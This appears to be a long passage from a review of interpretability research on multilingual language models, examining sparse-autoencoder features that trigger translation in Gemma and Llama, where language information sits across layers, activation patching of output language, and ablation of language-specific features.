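Translation is a convenient way to test whether a feature has the same function in different languages, because researchers can change the source, target and instruction languages separately. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model start translating. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B often fails to translate, and may comment on the text in English or repeat it instead. A language model used as a judge classified 19% of its English-to-Chinese and 42% of its English-to-Arabic outputs as unfaithful to the source.

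Wu and colleagues searched for the features using 98 English-to-Chinese examples:

1. They kept features that were active in at least 60% of the examples on one or more of three tokens: the last token of the source text, the name of the target language and the last token of the prompt. This left 1,004 candidates.
2. For each candidate, they set the activation to a high value and recorded how the SAE's output changed.
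3. They kept candidates whose changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the main direction for their layer. This left 45.

They then doubled the activation of individual features while the model was translating, and scored the results with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of a translation from the source text and a reference translation. Doubling feature 2291 in layer 12 raised the English-to-Chinese score from 73.6 to 78.0 and cut the share of unfaithful outputs from 19% to 10%. Doubling it also improved translation into Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the search had used no text in those languages. The model more often began its answer with a phrase such as "Translation:", which supports the idea that the feature starts the task.

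Wu and colleagues call the feature's function language-agnostic, but they varied only the target language. Every source text and instruction was in English, so the feature could equally be one for following English instructions to translate from English.

Their evidence for Llama is less direct. They found similar features in Llama 3.2 1B and used them to choose training examples, picking good translations on which the features were least active. Fine-tuning on 20,000 of these gave a COMET score of 77.9, compared with 76.4 when they chose examples by translation quality alone. The features' activity is therefore useful for choosing examples, but this doesn't show that the features start a translation.

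### Removing English from the search

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search in four settings chosen to remove English step by step. It uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer. The table gives the number of features that passed the first two filters.

| Translation | Language of the instruction | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
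|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | 42 | 45 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 | 104 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 | 206 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 | 65 |
| Passed in all four settings | | 22 | 22 |

The equal totals of 22 are a coincidence. In Gemma 2, more than half of the features from the English-to-Chinese search also passed in the other three settings, which is too much overlap to be due to chance when there were over 400,000 features to choose from.

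The full procedure has three stages:

1. **Frequent activity.** The feature must be active in more than 60% of cases at one of three places: just before the source text, at the name of the target language, or at the end of a translation added to the prompt. Its average activation must exceed 10 and be among the 50 highest (apparently within each layer, since as many as 206 features passed).
2. **A consistent direction.** The researchers set the feature to zero on each example and recorded the change in the model's activation at the last token. They kept the feature if a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in these changes.
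3. **A causal effect.** On 862 new examples, they either doubled the feature's activation at the last token of the prompt or set it to zero, and compared the COMET scores with those of the unmodified model.

The second stage may be much less selective than it sounds. If $a_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on input $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction, then setting the activation to $\alpha$ changes the SAE's output by

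$$(\alpha - a_j(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

At the feature's own layer, this change is a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_j$ on every input, so its direction is perfectly consistent for any active feature, whatever the feature does. The filter can separate features only if Nguyen and colleagues measured the change at a later layer, or included something else in the measurement, such as the SAE's reconstruction error. They do not specify the layer.

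Nguyen and colleagues found 42 features for English-to-Chinese translation, but neither of the two that Wu and colleagues had highlighted is among them. Both groups used the same model and sparse autoencoder dictionaries, though they describe looking at partly different tokens. The search by Nguyen and colleagues therefore supports the idea that Gemma 2 has a translation feature, but it doesn't confirm the two that Wu and colleagues highlighted.

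### One translation feature in each model

A feature that starts translations should improve them when doubled and damage them when set to zero. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only one of the 22 features in each model does this consistently. In Gemma 2 it is feature 5717 in layer 10, written (L10, 5717), and in Gemma 3 it is (L20, 2456). The table shows these two and four of the others. In each cell, the first number is the change in COMET after doubling the feature, and the second is the change after setting it to zero.

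| Feature | English to Chinese, English instruction | Chinese to English, Chinese instruction | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instruction | Chinese to Japanese, English instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (L10, 5717) | +4.61 / −5.85 | +2.33 / −0.49 | +5.22 / −3.96 | +3.66 / −4.79 |
| Gemma 2 (L24, 8119) | +1.80 / −3.07 | −1.13 / +0.84 | +1.01 / −1.89 | +0.91 / −1.44 |
| Gemma 2 (L25, 348) | −1.96 / −8.82 | −19.72 / +2.96 | −4.52 / −8.74 | −8.70 / −12.07 |
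| Gemma 3 (L20, 2456) | +1.40 / −3.29 | +1.45 / −3.49 | +2.23 / −3.78 | +0.59 / −4.15 |
| Gemma 3 (L18, 11066) | +0.58 / −0.62 | +0.72 / −1.30 | +0.95 / −0.46 | +0.79 / −1.95 |
| Gemma 3 (L12, 273) | −3.14 / −19.72 | −1.39 / −10.49 | −2.05 / −17.94 | −6.41 / −18.67 |

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the two chosen features in 23 settings, made up of the original four and 19 others. These also covered Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling (L10, 5717) improved the score in all 23, by between 1.00 and 7.46 points, and setting it to zero lowered the score in all 23. These are some of the additional settings:

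| Translation | Instruction | Gemma 2, doubled | Gemma 2, zero | Gemma 3, doubled | Gemma 3, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | English | +7.46 | −8.93 | +0.87 | −1.64 |
| English to Chinese | Vietnamese | +3.61 | −4.66 | +1.85 | −4.95 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Vietnamese | +2.54 | −2.50 | +2.44 | −4.84 |
| Japanese to Chinese | Japanese | +1.00 | −0.65 | +0.71 | −2.44 |
| Arabic to English | Arabic | +1.24 | −1.56 | −0.41 | +0.03 |

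In Gemma 3, doubling (L20, 2456) produced a statistically significant improvement in 19 of the 23 settings. Three of the four exceptions were translations into English, two from Arabic and one from Russian. With Arabic text and an Arabic instruction, neither change to the feature had a significant effect. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Gemma 3 already translates better than Gemma 2, which leaves less room for improvement.

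The features can work without English. Five of the 23 settings did not include it, and the scores moved in the expected direction in all five, although one of the improvements in Gemma 3 was too small to be significant. But all five were translations between Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters, so translations between, say, Arabic and Vietnamese would be a more demanding test.

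Most of the improvement seems to come from translating more often, not from choosing better words. Nguyen and colleagues used an automatic language identifier to count outputs not in the target language. For English to Chinese in Gemma 2, the share was 36% normally, 22% with the feature doubled and 53% with it set to zero. Given a news passage about strikes in Germany, for example, the model normally wrote an English introduction and then a Chinese translation. With the feature set to zero, it only summarised the passage in English. The count misses this kind of failure when the target is English, because an English summary is in the right language.

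To check whether the feature is specific to translation, they also doubled (L10, 5717) while Gemma 2 summarised texts and picked out names of people, places and organisations. The effects were small and inconsistent. But Gemma 2 was already very poor at these tasks. On a summarisation scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.007 in Arabic and no more than 0.131 in any language tested. If the feature helped with instructions in general, the benefit might not have shown up in such low scores.

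### Recurring features without the same effect

A feature recurs if it is active in each setting, and it has a transferable causal effect if changing it alters the model's behavior in the same way in each. The other 21 features in each model recur just as (L10, 5717) and (L20, 2456) do, but Nguyen and colleagues describe their effects as small, inconsistent or both.

Some of the inconsistent effects in Gemma 2 are large and follow a pattern. Doubling (L24, 8119) helped translation into Chinese and Japanese, and setting it to zero hurt. Both effects reversed for translation into English. The feature may be involved in producing Chinese and Japanese, or text that isn't English, rather than in starting translations. Setting (L25, 348) to zero had a similar effect, lowering scores by 9 to 12 points for Chinese and Japanese output but raising them by 3 points for English. Both features recur in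 all four settings, but they clearly don't do the same work in each.

In Gemma 3, the chosen feature, (L20, 2456), is less clearly distinct from the others. Six of the other 21 features, including (L18, 11066), moved the score in the expected direction in all eight measurements. Their effects were mostly below one point, but doubling (L18, 11066) helped slightly more than doubling the chosen feature in one of the four settings. The chosen feature stands out because setting it to zero does more damage.

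The choice of feature in Gemma 3 looks even less certain on a second measure that Nguyen and colleagues used, chrF++, which counts the short sequences of characters and words that a translation shares with a reference. Doubling (L20, 2456) lowered this score in 10 of the 23 settings, including two of the original four. (L18, 11066) had the expected effects, though small ones, in all four of those settings on both measures. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the chrF++ results broadly confirm the COMET results. That is true of Gemma 2, where doubling (L10, 5717) lowered chrF++ in only one setting, but in Gemma 3 it is true only of setting the feature to zero, not of doubling it. As they suggest, COMET may be better at detecting whether the model has translated at all.

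As a further control in Gemma 2, they doubled each of the 20 features that had passed in the English-to-Chinese setting but not in all four settings. The largest improvement was 0.65 points, compared with 4.61 for (L10, 5717), so requiring features to recur did not exclude a stronger feature from that list. The control doesn't cover features that passed only in settings with Chinese instructions, and it was not run on Gemma 3.

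### Important in every language

When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features assigned to all 15 languages, perplexity rose in every language. But a feature can matter in every language without representing the same concept in each. Suppose a feature helps the model predict verb endings in Turkish and spaces between words in English. Removing it would raise perplexity in both languages, as might removing a feature for "animal". The frequency rule excludes features for nearly all topics, so the suppressed features are more likely to track something like punctuation or the start of a new word.

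Feature (L12, 273) in Gemma 3 is an example of this ambiguity. Setting it to zero lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points in all four settings, far more than zeroing the chosen translation feature did. Doubling it also made the translations worse. Translation evidently depends on the feature being near its normal strength in every setting, but the feature could be needed for writing coherent text of any kind.

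An intervention can show that languages share a concept only if it causes a specific change that the concept predicts. The swaps in Claude meet this standard because replacing "small" with another adjective produced that adjective's opposite in three languages. Brinkmann and colleagues came close for grammar when they amplified a feminine feature and the people in a German translation became female. A general rise in perplexity is much less informative because almost any damage to the model could cause it.

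### What a negative single-feature test leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, and they acknowledge that the 21 others might work together. Suppose the model starts translating when the activations of two features total more than 1, and each activation is 1.2. Setting either one to zero leaves 1.2, so the model still translates. Doubling either one has no effect because the total already exceeds 1. Both features would fail the test, even though setting both to zero would stop the translation.

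The result of the causal test also depends on where features are changed and by how much. The search for features covered several points in the prompt and in an added translation, but the causal test changed them only at the last token of the prompt. A feature that acts mainly at the name of the target language could already have had its effect by then, because later tokens have already attended to that position. Doubling also changes a strongly active feature much more than a weakly active one. It adds 50 units of a feature's direction if the activation is 50, but only 5 if the activation is 5. Adding the same amount of each direction at every relevant token would be a fairer comparison.

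The 21 features may also serve the same function in every language, but one other than translation. Every prompt contains an instruction, the name of a language and a text. Features that mark these parts would recur in all four settings and might have little effect on whether the model translates. To find out, researchers would need to identify what each feature does in one language and then test for that effect in the others.

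The result also depends on the dictionary. With a sparser SAE for Gemma 3, only four features passed the consistency filter in preliminary tests. A different dictionary might split one direction into several features, each with a small effect, or merge several directions into one feature. A negative result for one feature therefore doesn't rule out a shared translation mechanism in the model.

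## Where the two kinds of feature sit in the network

In one common account of multilingual models, the early layers turn text into concepts shared by all languages, the middle layers work on those concepts, and the late layers turn the result back into a particular language. If so, language-specific features should be most common near both ends of the network, and shared features in the middle. The published layer counts fit this account only partly, and they are inconsistent with each other for the early layers.

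### Two layer counts

Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight of the 15 languages were distributed similarly, but features shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Language-specific features in Gemma 2 showed a similar trend.

Wong and colleagues got a different result for Llama 3.1 8B. They found the most language-specific features in the earliest and latest layers, with fewer in between. The late features also activated much more strongly than the early ones.

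Both groups found many language-specific features in late layers, but they disagree about early layers. One likely cause is that they attached their SAEs to different parts of the network. Wong and colleagues used the residual stream, which starts out as the vector for the token itself. A Thai word piece can be identified as Thai before any layer processes it, so an SAE on an early layer of the residual stream can have a Thai feature just because the input tokens are Thai. Andrylie and colleagues used the output of the feed-forward blocks, which contains only what each block adds to the residual stream, so the early outputs are less likely to repeat language information that is already there.

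In later layers, feed-forward feature counts show where the model adds information about the language, while residual-stream counts show where that information is present.

The selection thresholds probably matter too. Andrylie and colleagues used texts of about 40 tokens each. A feature that is active on two tokens in every text is active on only 5% of tokens, so it fails SAE-LAPE's 10% threshold, but it could pass LangFIR, which requires only one active token per sentence. Early features tend to be narrow in this way, while some in the last layer are active on almost a whole sentence. Andrylie and colleagues' count may therefore rise with depth partly because features become broader.

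Gemma Scope has dictionaries for both sites in every layer of Gemma 2, so researchers could apply both rules to both sites and see how much of the disagreement comes from the rule and how much from the site. For now, the early peak in LangFIR's counts is weak evidence that early layers do much language-specific processing, because the input tokens alone could produce it. The strong activations in late layers are also hard to interpret, because the residual stream usually grows as each layer adds to it, which may make features of any kind more strongly active there.

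### What the features promote

Andrylie and colleagues also checked which output tokens each language-specific feature makes more likely. They multiplied the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to convert its final vector into a score for each token, and turned the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathbf{d}).$$

Features from shallow layers mostly promoted generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages. Features from deeper layers increasingly promoted words and word endings in their own language. Andrylie and colleagues say this pattern and their layer counts support the view that late layers translate concepts back into a language.

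The calculation captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, and an early feature acts mostly through the layers after it. A feature in layer 2 that signaled Korean to every later layer could still look generic by this measure. The result is more informative about features in late layers, which have few layers left to act through.

### Shared features in other models

The location of shared features seems to vary from model to model. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that only 4% to 6% of features were shared across languages in layers 11 to 27 of Llama 3.2 3B, and the share did not clearly change with depth. In Qwen3 1.7B, the share rose from 11% in layer 16 to 62% in layer 26. The Llama figures start too late in the network to test whether shared features are concentrated early, but the Qwen figures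 are very different from the pattern that Andrylie and colleagues found. The type of SAE also matters, since the paper's modified SAEs raised the share to as much as 17% in some Llama layers.

In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on successive checkpoints of English-Japanese models and found that the models first learned the two languages separately and formed shared features later. The shared features appeared mostly in the middle layers, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

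### Repairing a failed translation

When a model processes ordinary Korean text, its input and output are both in Korean, so feature counts by layer from such text can't show whether a feature depends on the input language or the output language. The two languages differ in translation, which Qian and Scherrer (2026) used in *Language Defaults Before Content* to find out when a model determines the language of its output and when it determines the content.

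Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. The sentences come from FLORES+ and a similar parallel collection, so the two source texts have the same meaning. They compared 22 pairs of directions and used xCOMET-XL, an automatic translation score related to COMET, to select the sentences.

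Each prompt contains five example translations, then the source text, and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer ran the model on the successful prompt and recorded the residual-stream vector at the colon in one layer. They then ran the model on the failing prompt and replaced the vector at the same position and layer with the recorded one. This is activation patching applied to a whole vector instead of a single feature. They patched one layer at a time, and only while the model was producing its first new token, so any later change in the translation had to follow from that single edit.

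If the patch improved the translation, the vector could have supplied the meaning of the sentence or only a signal such as "write English". Qian and Scherrer therefore compared four kinds of donor (the vector put into the failing run). The table also shows how much each donor improved the match with the successful run's English reference translation, in chrF++ points. These scores cover the six pairs in which the successful direction was into English and the failing one was not.

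| Donor | What goes into the failing run | Gain, layer 15 | Gain, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The vector from the successful run on the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | The vector from a successful run on a different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | The average vector from all successful runs, rescaled to a normal length | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | The failing run's own vector, plus the average successful vector minus the average failing one | 6.7 | 29.4 |

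Only the matched donor comes from a successful run on the sentence being translated. If it does better than the shuffled donor, the vector must be supplying information about that sentence. If all four donors do equally well, the vector is supplying something the successful runs share.

### English, then content, then other languages

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. At layers 15 and 16, all four donors switched the output to English. A vector from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, so the switch does not depend on content. The mean difference also worked, which means adding one fixed direction is enough to change the language.

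Content began to transfer at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer tested this with seven pairs of translation directions that shared a target language, so that a patch could not improve the score by changing the language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 chrF++ points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. One layer earlier, the difference between them was 0.4 points.

A second task, the reading-comprehension test Belebele, gave the same layer. It has the same four-choice questions in many languages. Qian and Scherrer took questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and patched the successful run into the failing one. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

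The "content" that the patch transfers may be only the letter of the correct answer, since the answer options have the same order in every language. In translation, the model predicts its first word from the vector at the final colon, so the patch could be supplying only that word. The right first word would help a little and the wrong one would do harm, which would be consistent with the small gain and loss at layer 17. The experiments show that information about the particular sentence has reached the last token by layer 17, but not that the vector there holds the meaning of the whole sentence.

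For most targets other than English, the output did not switch until layers 22 to 24, and it switched less often. The best patches changed 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi. Between closely related languages, which Qian and Scherrer call sister languages, the figures were only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

The sister pairs are weak evidence for an exact layer. Each pair had about 150 sentences, so its typical switching layer depends on perhaps one or two dozen successful switches. The Khmer results are stronger evidence that other languages come later than English.

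Kashmiri, which Gemma writes very badly, is an exception. When the failing direction was into Kashmiri, the output switched at layer 17. The successful targets in these pairs included Russian and Ukrainian, so a layer 17 vector can already carry at least the information that the output should be in Cyrillic. Later layers may be needed mainly to override a target language that the model can write reasonably well.

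Qian and Scherrer also read out words from the unpatched model at each layer, as Wendler and colleagues did with Llama 2. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 10% or less up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. These readouts agree well with the patching results. Early readouts can be inaccurate, as Deng and colleagues have argued, but patching does not depend on them.

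### Whether English is a default

Qian and Scherrer describe the signal at layers 15 and 16 as a default towards English, which fits Wendler and colleagues' finding that the middle layers of Llama 2 are biased towards English. The patching results alone don't establish this. In all six pairs, the successful prompt specified English as the target language and the failing prompt specified another language. If every run had the same English default at layer 16, it would cancel out when the average failing vector was subtracted from the average successful one, and adding the difference could not switch the output to English. The runs must therefore differ in how strongly they are biased towards English at that layer, presumably because the prompts specify different target languages.

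The readouts are better evidence for a default to English. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English words such as "the" rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% at layer 33. The prompt had not asked for English output, so the middle layers do seem to lean towards English. But the source text was English, which could account for some of the effect. A translation from Chinese into Nynorsk would be more convincing.

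A more cautious reading of the patching results is that the model can settle on English earlier than on most other languages. This may also be true of other common languages in Latin script, because the output switched early in the only pair where a patch could change the target language to German.

### The same order in Qwen and Llama

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the layer where each effect began and, in brackets, its depth as a share of the network.

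| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 (47%) | 18 (56%) | 13 (41%) |
| Content | 17 (50%) | 19 (59%) | 14 (44%) |
| Specific target language | 24 (71%) | 28 (88%) | 24 (75%) |

The order is the same in all three models, though the depths differ. The last row comes from the sister pairs, so its exact figures are the least certain.

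The switch to English and the arrival of content are harder to separate in Llama than in Gemma. The effect of the patches built up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13 in Llama, but jumped between two layers in Gemma. At layer 13 in Llama, the matched donor also did better than the shuffled one by 0.7 points out of a total effect of 46.6, a small but statistically significant sign that some content had already arrived. Content clearly arrives no earlier than the English signal in Llama, but the exact gap of one layer may not mean much.

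The late stage fits the layer counts. In all three models, the patches could change the specific target language only in the last third of the network, where Andrylie and colleagues and Wong and colleagues also found many language-specific features. The counts have no obvious counterpart to the English switch near the middle, but English has few language-specific features under either rule, so a signal for English could easily go uncounted.

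### Looking for the English switch in SAE features

One direction is enough to switch Gemma's output to English, so that direction might be made up of a few SAE features. Qian and Scherrer tested this with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 262,000 features. The dictionaries reproduce the vector at the final colon with an error of only 4% to 10% of its length.

Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the mean difference, meaning the average successful vector minus the average failing one. For each pair of translation directions, Qian and Scherrer ranked the features and put the directions of the top $k$ into a matrix $X_k$. They then measured how much of $\mathbf{r}$ those directions can reproduce:

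$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \|\mathbf{r} - X_k\boldsymbol{\beta}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}.$$

The list $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ contains the amount of each feature's direction to use, and the minimum means using the best possible amounts. The fraction is the share of $\mathbf{r}$'s squared length left over. For example, suppose $\mathbf{r}$ is (3, 4) and the only feature points along (1, 0). It can reproduce only the 3, which leaves (0, 4), so the score is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. A second feature along (0, 1) would raise the score to 1.

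For the six pairs with English as the successful target, the top 50 features scored 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The score was lowest in the two layers where patching switches the language. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised the layer 15 score only to 0.54. Scores at that layer varied a lot between pairs, so the size of the dip is uncertain.

A score of 0.48 is low compared with those of the neighbouring layers but far above chance. Gemma's vectors have 2,560 entries, so 50 random directions would reproduce only about 2% of $\mathbf{r}$. The features capture roughly half of the English direction, and the other half is either spread over many more features or missing from the dictionary.

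Qian and Scherrer then tried to switch the output language using features alone. They removed the active features associated with the failing direction, added features associated with the successful one, or did both. At the layer where the switch begins, 76% to 97% of outputs were in English with the matched, mean and mean-difference donors. With the sparse interventions, only 0% to 5% were in English, the same as with no intervention. Using a smaller dictionary or making the intervention four times as strong gave the same result.

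The failure is striking, but the two tests did not use the same set of features. For the interventions, Qian and Scherrer kept only features they could match to the relevant languages from the text that activates them most. This left three to seven per layer, compared with 50 in the calculation of $R^2$. It would have excluded any feature that helps switch the output to English but is not recognisable as an English feature. A more direct test would add the best combination of all 50 features to the failing run, and then add the leftover part of $\mathbf{r}$ separately. If only the leftover part switched the language, that would show that the top features miss what switches the language.

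### Features that vary with the sentence

The same dictionaries were better at separating content from the rest of the vector. Qian and Scherrer divided the active features in each successful vector into those active in at least 90% of the examples for that pair and those that varied from sentence to sentence. They removed the varying features from the matched donor and patched in what was left.

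Removing the features that vary with the sentence improved the result by 4.6 chrF++ points at layer 16, but worsened it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 points at layer 28. These features therefore start to help at layer 17, which is also the first layer where the matched donor clearly beat the shuffled one. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen active features did much more damage at every layer tested. This is good evidence that the division captures something the model uses, at least in Gemma.

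### Sister languages

The directions that separate sister languages gave the opposite result from the English direction. At layers 24 and 25, the top 50 features scored between 0.91 and 0.95 for Nynorsk against Swedish and for Ukrainian against Russian, so the dictionary can represent these distinctions well. Yet no feature that Qian and Scherrer identified switched the output from one sister language to the other.

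They conclude that a dictionary can represent a language signal well even if the signal has no causal effect at the last token. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the features themselves. Patching in the whole matched vector switched only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without a patch, and a handful of features from that vector could hardly do better. The choice of layer does not explain the weak effect, since a patch at the same layer switched 76% of outputs when the successful target was English.

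One possible reason is that the patch acts only while the model generates the first new token. An English first word commits the model to English, but many words are the same in Ukrainian and Russian, or in Nynorsk and Swedish. After such a word, the model can continue in the original target language, which the prompt names and shows in five examples. Patching several tokens in a row would test this explanation.

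Qian and Scherrer caution that a patch at the last token may fail because the signal is in the vectors of other tokens, is spread over several parts of the model, or alters the output only when several layers are changed at once. Their results show which information can affect the output from that position, but the model may have computed that information elsewhere. The failure of the sparse interventions also depends on the dictionary and on how they chose the features, so a different dictionary might contain a small set of features that switches the output to English. The sparse interventions also failed on Qwen, but its SAEs reproduce the vector at this position too poorly for a failure to mean much, and Llama's SAEs reproduce it even less accurately.

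## Removing one language by ablating its features

If a model uses its French features to predict French, removing them should make it worse at French but not at other languages. In Gemma and Llama, removing a language's features usually hurts performance in that language much more than in others. It is less clear what the model has lost.

### Three ways to remove a feature

Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both use directional ablation, which removes an activation's whole component along one feature's direction. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

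$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

The product $\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along the direction. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the product is 3, so the component along the direction is (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 4).

Setting a feature's SAE activation to zero removes only what the SAE attributes to that feature, so the result can differ from directional ablation when feature directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary has features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the SAE describes the activation (3, 4) as 5 units of the second feature only. Setting the first feature to zero then changes nothing, because it is already inactive. Directional ablation would still remove 3 units along (1, 0), all of which came from the second feature.

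Andrylie and colleagues instead subtract a fixed amount of the direction at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, z^{\max}\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where $z^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in their multilingual text. If $z^{\max}$ is 20 and $\alpha$ is −0.2, they subtract 4 units. This turns (3, 4) into (−1, 4), which overshoots zero. It also turns (0, 4) into (−4, 4), so it changes text that had nothing in that direction to begin with.

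### Ablating two features in one layer

Deng and colleagues ablated the two top-ranked features for each of the nine non-English languages in their FLORES set, one layer at a time, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss. They did this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In all three models, ablating a language's features raised the loss much more on that language than on the others. The increase varied a lot from layer to layer. Deng and colleagues conclude that these features are crucial for generating the language, and that ablating them can remove the model's abilities in that language alone.

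The selection rule makes a small effect on other languages likely, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. A feature that ranks high for Thai usually activates weakly on Arabic text. The model's activations on Arabic text therefore tend to have only a small component in that feature's direction, and removing it changes little. A small effect isn't guaranteed, though, because an inactive feature's direction can still overlap with those of active features, as in the example above.

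The rise on the target language is more informative, but it needs a control that neither Deng and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report. Removing any large component from a Thai activation might make the model worse at predicting Thai, so a fair comparison would remove an equally large component along a feature that is active on Thai text but isn't specific to Thai.

### When a French feature is also a Spanish one

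Deng and colleagues examined French more closely by ablating its top two features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, separately and together, and measuring the loss on French, Spanish and Japanese text. The loss rose most on French. It also rose noticeably on Spanish in some layers, but barely changed on Japanese in any layer.

In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish, so ablating it to remove French also removes one of the model's main Spanish features.

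Whether the ablation looks selective can depend on which other languages the researchers test. If they had compared French only with Japanese, the second French feature would have looked specific to French in every layer.

### Why two features do more damage than their sum

In some layers, ablating both French features raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one alone. Deng and colleagues call this synergy, and report similar patterns for Spanish and Thai features and in the two larger models. But on Spanish and Japanese text, ablating both French features raised the loss by about the sum of the separate increases.

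Synergy sounds like an interaction between the features, but the way loss is calculated can produce it without one. Suppose the model's probability of continuing in French depends on a score $s$:

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

The score is normally 4, and each of the two French features contributes 3 to it.

| Features ablated | Score | Probability of French | Loss from the choice of language |
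|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Both | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Ablating one of the two features adds about 0.3 to the loss, and ablating both adds about 2.1. The features' contributions to the score add up, but the loss rises slowly at first because the model initially gives French a probability close to 1, and one feature is nearly enough to keep it there.

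The same reasoning explains why Japanese shows no synergy. Each change is close to zero, and effects that small are additive. In Spanish, one shared feature probably causes most of the damage, so also ablating the other French feature makes little difference. The finding is good evidence that both features support the prediction of French, but it doesn't show that they depend on each other.

The order of operations may also matter. When Wong and colleagues ablate several features, they subtract the components one after another, which doesn't completely remove both of two overlapping directions. For example, removing the component of (3, 4) along (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) then leaves (−1.92, 1.44), which again has a component along (1, 0), now with the opposite sign. If Deng and colleagues used the same procedure, some of the extra damage could come from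 this reversal.

### Stronger effects in later layers

Wong and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with features selected by LangFIR. They used 100 FLORES+ sentences per language, held out from the selection, and again ablated the top two features in one layer at a time. For Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, the loss rose substantially on the target language, and the effects on the other languages were negligible. The replication is useful because LangFIR finds its features without comparing languages. But the five languages include no pair as close as French and Spanish, so the replication doesn't test the case where Deng and colleagues saw the most spillover.

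The increases were generally larger in later layers, although less so for Chinese. Wong and colleagues take this as further evidence that information about the language is concentrated there.

There are at least two other explanations. After an ablation in an early layer, the model has many layers left in which to recover the language from the rest of the residual stream, whereas after one near the end it has almost none. Late features also activate more strongly, so ablating one usually removes a component with a larger norm. An early layer could therefore contain just as much information about the language and still show a smaller effect. Ablating the language's features in every layer from some point onwards would reduce the first problem, because the model could not simply restore the ablated directions in the next layer.

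### Suppressing features in every layer at once

Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all of a language's features in all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and did the same with language-specific neurons. They subtracted the features from the output of the feed-forward blocks instead of from the residual stream.

The table shows results for six languages at $\alpha = -0.1$, the weakest setting tested. The paper reports changes in perplexity, converted here to changes in cross-entropy loss so that languages can be compared. The "other" columns give the largest increase among the 14 non-target languages.

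| Target language | Features: target | Features: other | Neurons: target | Neurons: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| French | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Italian | 1.43 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Portuguese | 2.90 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Ablating a language's features always harmed that language most. Suppressing French neurons, however, harmed Portuguese more than French, and suppressing Hindi neurons harmed Turkish much more than Hindi. Andrylie and colleagues conclude that features have stronger and more isolated effects than neurons, which is right for most of these languages.

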